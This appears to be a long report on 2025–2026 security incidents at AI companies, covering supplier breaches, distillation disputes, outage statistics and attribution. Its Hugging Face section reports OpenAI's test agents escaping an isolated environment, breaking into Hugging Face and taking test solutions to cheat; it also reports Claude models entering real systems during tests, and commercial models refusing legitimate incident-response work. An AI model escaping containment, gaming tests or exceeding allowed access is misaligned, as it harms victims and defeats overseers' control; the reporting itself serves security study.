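Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic says AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI has offered customers tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3. Even the US agencies call it legitimate and useful in their advisory. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has defended learning from other models, though Nvidia profits when more companies train models.

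AI companies that complain of copying are also open to a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. An author whose books were used to train a chatbot may fairly wonder why its answers deserve more protection than the books did. The Decoder treated Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft as ironic.

Definitions of adversarial distillation also differ. OpenAI defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS limits the term to copying for a foreign adversary or a company the adversary controls. CNAS's definition would exclude an American start-up that used the same false accounts to collect the same answers. That limit makes sense in a paper on national security, but it doesn't help a provider decide which accounts to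 close.

How the copier got the answers is a more useful test of whether the copying was an attack. "Attack" is a strong word if the copier paid under a real name and only broke the provider's terms. Opening thousands of accounts under false details is closer to fraud, and CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be a crime under US law. The operators of the July campaign went further and defeated a technical protection to read text that OpenAI had encrypted. Security engineers would call that an attack on confidentiality whoever was responsible, even an American company.

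## Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers, 2025 to 2026

Attackers can't get an AI company's internal files or its customers' details by distillation, and they usually don't need to attack the model to steal them. AI companies, like other businesses, buy outside software to track sales, manage staff and count website visitors. That software holds copies of their data or has permission to fetch it. DeepSeek exposed its own database in January 2025, but in several later cases intruders got in through a supplier's product.

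### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat assistant for companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, such as the customer databases that Salesforce hosts. A customer approves the connection once, and Drift then keeps an access token, a secret string that lets it connect again without a password. A thief who copies the token can connect too, and to Salesforce this looks like normal activity by Drift.

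Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE. From 8 August to at least 18 August, thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They had written a program to do the copying, which let them work quickly. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reported that Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

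Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Salesloft did not say that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers learned of the thefts from Google six days later. Customers who had read only Salesloft's notice would have renewed the connection without checking what had already gone through it.

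On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email product, according to the security company Field Effect. The thieves had used them on 9 August to read a small number of mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's office software. Wiz passed on advice to treat every credential connected to Drift as compromised, whichever service it gave access to.

The thieves targeted Drift for its connections, and any other program with the same permissions would have worked as well. The theft did not involve Drift's language model or any flaw in Salesforce, and Google's core systems stayed safe. The thieves' identity is disputed. Field Effect reports that Google suspected a group based in China, while Krebs on Security called the hackers unidentified. An extortion group named ShinyHunters claimed responsibility.

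### What Mixpanel knew about OpenAI's customers

OpenAI tracked usage of platform.openai.com, its website for API customers, with a tool from the analytics company Mixpanel. Hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, and Mixpanel detected this on 8 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not hand over a copy of the stolen data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day.

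The stolen file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account ID numbers. Chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details and identity documents were not exposed, so OpenAI did not ask customers to change their passwords or keys. It warned them instead about phishing messages, which are much more convincing when they include the recipient's name and correct account number.

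OpenAI corrected its notice on 19 December. The original mentioned only API users, but the file also covered some ChatGPT users who had logged in to the developers' site or asked the help centre for support. OpenAI said it had notified them in November with everyone else.

OpenAI's own systems were not breached, as the company stressed, but customers had given their details to OpenAI, which let Mixpanel collect them. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and started reviewing its other suppliers. The more basic remedy is to send suppliers less data. Measuring how people use a website does not require their names or email addresses, because a random number can distinguish one visitor from another.

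Information that looks harmless can also help with a later break-in. In 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, by guessing its online address. Tom's Hardware reports that the group had learned how Anthropic named its earlier models through a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Guessing the address should not be enough to open a restricted model, so some other control must also have been weak. Mercor faced several class actions over the breach, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

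### A malicious update to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers use models from many companies through one interface. Its developer, BerriAI, published the advisory describing an earlier flaw in how LiteLLM handles keys. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts the program's downloads at about 97 million a month. Most come from automated systems that fetch the program whenever they rebuild an application.

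On 24 March 2026, attackers who call themselves TeamPCP published two altered versions of a software package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Hidden code in both versions collected passwords and keys from the machines of people who installed them and sent these to the attackers. The stolen data could include API keys, cloud credentials and the secrets that companies use to publish their own software.

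The attackers had reached LiteLLM through other companies' products. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when they tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. They then compromised products of Checkmarx, a security company, and on 27 March a package called telnyx. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated system that builds their releases, and the attackers got in through it, according to ThreatCluster's *LiteLLM Python Package Compromised in Major Supply Chain Attack by TeamPCP*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* adds that they took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account. Both reports could be correct if the altered Trivy leaked the credentials for that account.

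The attack was discovered partly by luck when, according to OpenSourceMalware, someone installing another program that depended on LiteLLM noticed a file that should not have been there. The attackers had also changed the descriptions of 15 of BerriAI's code repositories to boast that they owned the company. Security companies published warnings the same day, and PyPI blocked access to the project.

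ThreatCluster says the altered versions were available for about two hours, while CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) says 40 minutes. LiteLLM's usual download rate implies about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, or 270,000 in two hours. These figures are upper limits at best, because developers often set their systems to keep using an older version, and those systems were safe. Comparitech reports that the attackers are believed to have taken about 500,000 credentials. This is possible, since one machine can hold many, but the number is unconfirmed.

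### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish models and datasets, so its computers process files from strangers. In July 2026 an attacker uploaded a dataset that used two features of the processing software to run the attacker's code on one of these computers. The attacker collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services from that machine and, over a weekend, moved into several groups of internal servers.

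Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week it detected the break-in. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean. An altered model or program could have spread to users, as LiteLLM's did. At the time, the company was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. It closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to the police.

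An AI system that looks for odd patterns in Hugging Face's security records alerted the company to the attack. The company could tell that the attacker was also an AI system because it had carried out tens of thousands of actions from many short-lived machines. Investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken a person about 35 working days. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours.

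Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial models, but these refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The investigators then ran the freely available model GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it. It did not oppose safety filters in general, and the providers' filters would not have stopped this attacker.

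On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its. It had been testing how well its models, with their usual safeguards reduced, could attack computer systems. The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet. They went to Hugging Face for secret material that would help them cheat in the test, and took test solutions from its main database. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data.

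In its announcement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack, contained it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and staff found the evidence a day later.

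Hugging Face published a fuller, 23-page account on 29 July, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its own report in August, along with an outside analysis by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. The two groups counted about 700 agents in the attack. One agent had found credentials for Hugging Face and devised the malicious dataset, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same route. Break-ins by people seldom grow that fast, because the attackers have to recruit and brief one another first.

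### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up, also used AI agents, but it meant to break in. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded it months earlier. It sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Cathedral carried out its test under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in the company's systems.

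*The Washington Post* reported on 26 October 2026, citing a draft of Cathedral's report, that the agents had needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Nobody has publicly named the software or the flaws.

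Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic said that Cathedral could not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It informed federal officials and turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

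Anthropic objected to Cathedral's account, saying that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules, and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. The objection about disclosure is the most serious, because a company can't be sure what it has lost if a tester leaves out some of what they did. Anthropic's logs could settle the point, but it has not published them.

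Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure covers only the successful part of the work, and the whole attempt took much longer. Anthropic also said that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, which implies that the monitoring missed the rest, and that it cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic as saying it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

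Cathedral had an interest in making the break-in look alarming. Investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request and agreed the problem was significant. In Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), he calls the risk from connected outside applications a huge problem for everyone. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, which seems fair. Anthropic's own software apparently withstood days of attack, which made its suppliers' software the obvious next target.

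### How much time the intruders had

In all five cases the intruders got in without attacking the language model that customers used. Drift, Mixpanel and the tools at Anthropic were suppliers' products with access to data. LiteLLM was a component that other companies had built into their systems. Hugging Face is a partial exception because the weakness was in how it processed datasets, so choosing its suppliers more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

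The first public account was often incomplete. Salesloft left out the theft, OpenAI left out some of the affected users, and Hugging Face could not yet say whether customers had lost data. Companies have to send early notices before they know everything, so customers should treat the first list of what stayed safe as provisional. The assurances about chats and model weights come from the companies themselves, which are the only ones with the logs.

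The time intruders had before anyone noticed varied enormously.

| Case | Start of the known activity | Discovery | First public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Inside Salesloft from March 2025, copying data from 8 August | 19 or 20 August | 20 August |
| Mixpanel | – | 8 or 9 November 2025 | 26 November, from OpenAI |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | Within about two hours | The same day |
| Hugging Face | 8 July 2026, busiest from 11 July | In the week of 13 July | 16 July |
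| Anthropic | – | Partly by its own monitoring, before Cathedral reported it | 26 October 2026 |

Discovering a break-in quickly limits the damage only if the intruder hasn't already finished. Salesloft cancelled the tokens two days after the last theft that Google dated. LiteLLM's attackers lost their access after two hours, but that may have been enough time to collect hundreds of thousands of credentials.

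Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's admission, disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three told Anthropic they had not detected the intrusions. The models got in through weak passwords and exposed connections, according to The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises*, so better basic security might have kept them out.

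### Defending at the attacker's speed

A 12-hour attack that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends 51 hours before staff arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday. The agents at Hugging Face were most active from a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

People may react too slowly to hundreds of agents, as with the shortest floods, so some of the response has to be automatic. Software can easily recognise and disconnect a sales tool that usually reads a few dozen records an hour and then starts copying the whole database. This will sometimes interrupt an employee who had a good reason to copy the records, but a company can do without its sales tool for an afternoon more easily than it can shut down its chatbot and lock out every customer. Business software is therefore a sensible place to start with automatic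 shut-offs, and several of these break-ins came through it.

Automatic shut-offs will not catch an intruder who moves slowly, as the ones inside Salesloft apparently did for months. Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials help against both slow and fast intruders. MWE's dates suggest that the thieves took Drift's tokens by the end of June, in which case the tokens still worked at least 39 days later. Short-lived tokens would not have helped if the thieves had also stolen the means of renewing them.

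Faster attackers also make it harder to decide when to install updates. The Deep View reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers now exploit 88% of known flaws within two days, which is a good reason to install repairs immediately. But companies that installed LiteLLM's new versions immediately lost their keys, and waiting a day would have protected them. A company can rush repairs for flaws that attackers are known to use and hold back routine releases until others have examined them. This would have protected most of LiteLLM's users, but it would not help if attackers disguised their code as an urgent repair. TeamPCP had already tampered with Trivy, a security product.

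## How incidents are recorded and attackers identified

Hugging Face could reconstruct its break-in because it had logs of what the intruder did. When a chatbot stops working, outsiders usually see only an error message, which can result from an attack, a rush of customers or an engineer's mistake. Anyone counting attacks has to separate them from a much larger number of ordinary failures.

### Counting outages

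Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting website Downdetector, examined 471 days of American users' reports, up to April 2026, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. It counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. By this measure, the four AI services had six days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Ookla* (2026), a summary by the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

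This measure exaggerates the trouble at a service that is growing quickly. NoCode.tech, a website for people who build apps without programming, points out that Ookla took each median over the whole period. Disruption at Claude became noticeable only in July 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc, and its average daily reports tripled between February and March 2026, so its median was probably well below its recent level. Suppose a service gets 20 reports a day for 300 days, and then its customers increase 15-fold. The median stays at 20, so an ordinary day with 300 reports counts as a major disruption, even though each customer has no more trouble than before. The measure favors ChatGPT, which produced some of the largest spikes but had few qualifying days because its median was high.

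The total for the three services other than Claude was 12 days in early 2026 and at most six a year earlier, so it at least doubled. This increase is smaller than the headline figure but more reliable.

The reports don't show what went wrong. Some of the largest spikes in Ookla's data came from faults at cloud companies, such as a DNS fault at Amazon on 20 October 2025 that drew more than 315,000 reports. Downdetector can also fail during a large outage. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records about 22 hours of problems with Downdetector in November 2025, which Ookla linked to a fault at Cloudflare.

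### A fault that looked like an attack

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network began returning errors for many of the sites it protects, including ChatGPT. Its engineers could see far more than any outsider, but they at first wrongly suspected a huge DDoS attack, as Cloudflare (2025) admitted the same day.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model needs a file that lists the traits to examine, and a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began listing many traits more than once. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed on machines across the network.

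The failures came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's servers, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's network. The suspicion was reasonable because the operators of the Aisuru botnet had recently sent a series of very large floods of traffic. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. The engineers became confident about the cause at 13:37, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

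Outside measurements could rule out some explanations. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that servers were answering with error codes, which indicated a fault in processing rather than in the network links. That made a simple traffic flood unlikely, but the measurements alone could not exclude an attack, because an application-layer attack that overloads the servers can produce similar errors.

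### Which causes companies published

Cloudflare's account is unusually detailed and includes the faulty query. AI companies have often published much less. None of the companies in the table publicly blamed an attack for these outages.

| Outage | Length | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 3 October 2025 | 2.5 hours | An error at an unnamed supplier, which exposed a fault in Anthropic's own systems |
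| DeepSeek's chatbot, 29–30 March 2026 | About 7 hours | None |
| ChatGPT's website, 14 July 2026 | 40 minutes | A change that sent too much traffic to too few servers |
| Claude, 3 September 2026 | Nearly 3 hours | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok, 3 September 2026 | 3.5 hours | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, itself unexplained |
| ChatGPT, 3 September 2026 | About 2 hours | A "routing error" |
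| DeepSeek, 14 October 2026 | – | Still under investigation when reported |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*. In the July case, OpenAI (2026) explained that its engineers had sent a small part of its capacity much more traffic than they intended. Users got the errors and timeouts that a flood would cause, although total demand hadn't risen. OpenAI fixed the problem by reversing the change.

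*DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the March outage of DeepSeek's chatbot was its longest since early 2025. DeepSeek quickly announced an attack in January 2025, so its silence in March may mean there wasn't one. But a company might also keep quiet about an embarrassing mistake, or about an attack to avoid encouraging more.

The recorded length of an outage can depend on who measures it. International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 12 DeepSeek incidents in 30 days, with 67 minutes of disruption in total. The same article mentions an incident on 1 October, within those 30 days, that lasted 2 hours and 45 minutes. The figures may differ because one tracker counts only complete failures while another also counts partial ones.

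The outages of 3 September 2026 attracted more speculation because they overlapped. Claude's main problems began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed shortly before 15:00. Users also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google did not confirm any. Many news accounts blamed Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no matching entry in Azure's published history. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

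A single failure in Memphis probably affected both Claude and Grok, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. The best clue is that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed its Memphis data centre for the outage and apologised to its "compute partners", as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX at Colossus 1, which is in Memphis. A separate problem with one Claude model had started earlier, at 12:37, and is harder to explain.

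OpenAI's routing error may have been an unrelated mistake. ITPro mentions another theory, that people locked out of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Both could be true if the extra users exposed a routing fault. Nothing published points to an attack, although three competitors failing within two hours would look suspicious to anyone unaware that two of them shared a data centre.

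### Status pages and what others made of them

A status page is usually the first official record of an outage, but the company that runs the service writes it. Notebookcheck reported that on 3 September, complaints on Downdetector rose before the companies posted anything. Status pages also show how common small failures are. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July 2026 and 19 in August. It reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, which means about 467 minutes of downtime (0.36% of 129,600 minutes).

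A company under pressure may name a cause before it has had time to check. DeepSeek announced a "large-scale malicious attack" after about two hours of monitoring, according to *DeepSeek hit with ‘large-scale’ cyber-attack after AI chatbot tops app stores*, a Guardian report reposted by Dissent (2025). In a separate incident, Cloudflare's engineers spent about two hours looking for an attacker when there was none. DeepSeek's claim is believable mainly because three security companies also observed attacks.

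Reports of an incident can drop the caution of the original statement. In November 2023 OpenAI wrote only that its traffic was "reflective of a DDoS attack" and did not name an attacker. *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, states that an investigation had confirmed the attack. Paganini (2023), in *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services*, stated as fact that Anonymous Sudan was responsible and called the group pro-Russian. An engineer at the security company LogRhythm went further, telling The CyberWire that it was "a Russian state-sponsored hacking group". CPO Magazine (2023) was more cautious, noting that OpenAI had offered no technical evidence against any group and that criminals sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out.

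Company threat reports, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI on the copying of their models, contain much more detail than status notices. But companies choose which cases to publish, so a year without a report on stolen keys would not show that thefts had stopped.

### Why databases miss attacks on AI services

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. In early December 2026, its *DeepSeek* page listed eight incidents. Three concerned criminals or spies who used AI agents to break into other organisations, and another concerned the copying of Claude, which DeepSeek and others were accused of. The page did not list the traffic floods of January 2025 or the open database that Wiz found.

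The database's format may explain this. Each entry records who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. These categories suit a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but they fit poorly when the chatbot is the target of a flood of traffic and its software works as designed. The database does show clearly when a claim is uncertain. The title of the entry on Claude begins "Anthropic Said", so readers can see that the accusation comes from the alleged victim.

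The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then summarises each event and classifies it as an "AI incident" that caused harm, a "hazard" that might have caused harm, or background. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

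OECD's system classifies outages inconsistently. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* counts a disruption of under an hour as an incident, while stating that it affected no critical infrastructure. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) classifies a ChatGPT outage with about 250 complaints as a disruption of critical infrastructure. An entry from a few days later, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), concludes that ChatGPT is not critical infrastructure. That entry also alternates between counting an outage as harm and not counting it, then repeats the same sentence dozens of times.

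One event can also be recorded twice. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) and *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) both cover the outages of 3 September. The first lists Gemini among the outages that companies had supposedly confirmed. The second dates the outages to June 2024 and suggests that Azure caused them.

The attacks on DeepSeek are harder to find in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) treats the open database as an incident. A news article under that entry also mentioned the cyberattacks, but the system classified it as "complementary information" because DeepSeek's AI had not clearly caused any harm. The attacks appear to have no entry of their own, although a fault that stopped people uploading files for about four hours has one, OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex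 Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026). Counting the monitor's entries would therefore give a poor estimate of how often people attack AI services. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more sensibly, to track how much news coverage each kind of risk receives.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from an American research organisation, sorts attacks on AI systems by method and illustrates them with selected cases, including Tay. It helps companies check their defences but isn't meant to count attacks. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) follows cyberattacks with a political side and records who blamed whom and on what basis. That approach would suit the attack on ChatGPT, for which security companies and prosecutors gave different accounts of who was responsible. It is less suited to key thefts, which are usually ordinary crimes.

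### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, but most concern leaked data or serious physical harm. The table lists the main EU and US reporting duties as originally adopted.

| Rule | Who must report what | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, 2016) | Any organisation covered by the law, if a breach of personal data puts people at risk | National data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
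| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2, 2022) | Cloud, data-centre and other listed providers, after a significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay |
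| US securities rules (2023) | Companies with listed shares, after a cyber incident that matters to investors | The public, through a securities filing | Four business days after deciding that it matters |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most powerful models, after a "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

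An attack like the one on ChatGPT in 2023 could fall outside most of these rules. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A day-long chatbot outage would rarely qualify. California's law covers the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. NIS2 is the most likely to apply to a flood of traffic, if the AI service counts as a cloud service, which may depend on how the company offers it.

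Most of these reports also go to officials in confidence, so they don't improve the public count. Researchers would learn more if regulators published regular totals that separated attacks from internal faults, without naming the companies.

AI developers also share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to advanced models, and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement.

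### What evidence can identify an attacker

Attribution involves several separate questions. Investigators may know which machines sent the traffic but not who controlled them. They may also identify a botnet's operator without learning which customer ordered the attack.

Internet addresses are usually the first evidence available, but they often lead only to a proxy or a hacked device. To trace a connection further, investigators need records from whoever runs each machine along the way. A proxy operator may keep no records, or may be in a country whose authorities won't help. Addresses are also reassigned, so a location looked up weeks later may be wrong.

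Investigators can use malware to identify the tool used in an attack, as XLab did with RapperBot, but not the customer who ordered the attack. A program's control servers are better evidence than its name or any slogan in its code, because they are harder to disguise.

Payment records led Peterson to the suspects in both the Anonymous Sudan and RapperBot cases. The person who pays for a server usually uses it, but a careful criminal could pay through a stolen account or a friend, so investigators need other evidence that the account's owner controlled the server. Private researchers can seldom get payment records.

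AI companies investigating distillation have account metadata, which victims of a simple flooding attack lack because that traffic doesn't go through a login. Some metadata is easy to fake, such as the label identifying the sender's software, which is text the sender supplies. An impostor could also make requests match an employee's public profile, but someone who expected nobody to examine the requests would have had little apparent reason to frame Moonshot's senior staff. Resellers are a more realistic problem because they mix several customers' requests in one account.

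Timing is rarely enough to identify an attacker. A public claim of responsibility made during an outage is somewhat better evidence, but its strength depends on how often outages happen.

A group's claim to have caused an outage proves little by itself, but a provider's report of hostile traffic can make it much more credible. As an invented example, suppose that a group causes one outage in 50. It claims 90% of its real attacks and 5% of the outages it didn't cause. Of 1,000 outages, the group causes 20 and claims 18 of them, and it also claims 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 claims, or 27%, are true. Now suppose that the provider reports hostile traffic in 80% of the group's attacks and in 5% of the other outages. If the two signals are independent, the provider reports hostile traffic for about 14 of the true claims and 2.5 of the false ones, so a claim backed by such a report has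 an 85% chance of being true. The signals may not be independent, however, since a provider could start looking for an attack because a group has claimed one.

Seized servers can provide much stronger evidence, especially if investigators can test the records, as Peterson did with Anonymous Sudan's database. But investigators can't tell from a list of commands how much damage an attack did, because a command to attack ChatGPT might have been sent when the service was already failing. Operators can also delete their records, as Foltz did.

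A confession is more convincing when it could harm the person making it. Ahmed Omer's alleged admissions to the FBI are more convincing than Anonymous Sudan's Telegram posts because the admissions exposed him to prison, while the posts attracted customers. Suspects may also confess to a smaller role or blame someone else. The people who wrote to Microsoft's lawyers about Storm-2139 blamed someone else, so their emails are better as leads than as proof.

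### Who benefits from the answer

The people who explain an incident may benefit from the explanation they give. A company that failed to prepare for its own popularity can use an attack as an excuse. Blaming high demand can also help a company. When Altman blamed interest in OpenAI's new features in November 2023, he was also telling people how popular they were. Security companies attract customers by describing dangerous attackers, AI developers that accuse rivals of copying want protection from competition, and prosecutors want convictions. Their statements may still be true, but outsiders should give more weight to evidence they can check and to admissions that embarrass whoever makes them, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

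The table compares the main attributions. The last column is a judgement about the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Case | Claimed culprit | Who says so | Public evidence | Confidence deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Anonymous Sudan | The group and US prosecutors | Claims during the outage, a seized server, alleged admissions about running the group | Fairly high, but no known verdict |
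| The same | The Russian state | Some security specialists and news outlets | Use of Russian, links to KillNet, choice of targets | Very low |
| DeepSeek floods, January 2025 | Attackers in the United States | Suggested in Chinese reports | American addresses, many of them VPN exits | Very low |
| The wave of 30 January 2025 | RapperBot, run by Ethan Foltz and a partner | XLab for the attack, US prosecutors for the operator | XLab's monitoring, payment records, Foltz's admission that he ran the botnet | High for the botnet, but the customer is unknown |
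| Theft of Azure OpenAI access, 2024 | Four named people in Storm-2139 | Microsoft | A detailed civil complaint | Fairly high, but untested in court |
| Operation Bizarre Bazaar, 2025–2026 | A seller known as Hecker | Pillar Security | Honeypot records and an alias | Moderate for the operation, low for the person's identity |
| Copying of Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic | Descriptions of metadata, which remains private | Fairly high for DeepSeek and Moonshot, moderate for MiniMax |
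| Extraction of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 2026 | People working for Moonshot | OpenAI | No technical evidence | Moderate |
| Drift token theft, 2025 | A group based in China, or ShinyHunters | Google, according to Field Effect, and ShinyHunters itself | Conflicting claims | Low |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | An admission, detailed reports and an outside analysis | Very high |

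The accusations of copying would be the easiest to strengthen, because Anthropic and OpenAI have the account records. They could let independent investigators examine the records in confidence and publish a judgement. An accused company could respond to the same investigators, for example by showing which accounts its staff had used and where its training data came from. METR and Redwood Research have already published an outside analysis of another incident, the Hugging Face attack.

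## Attacks on AI services in conflicts between states, 2025 to 2026

Attacks on AI services became a dispute between China and the United States in the last week of January 2025. While floods of traffic were still disrupting DeepSeek, Chinese state media blamed the United States for the attacks, and American officials suggested that DeepSeek had built its models from American ones.

### Two accusations in one week

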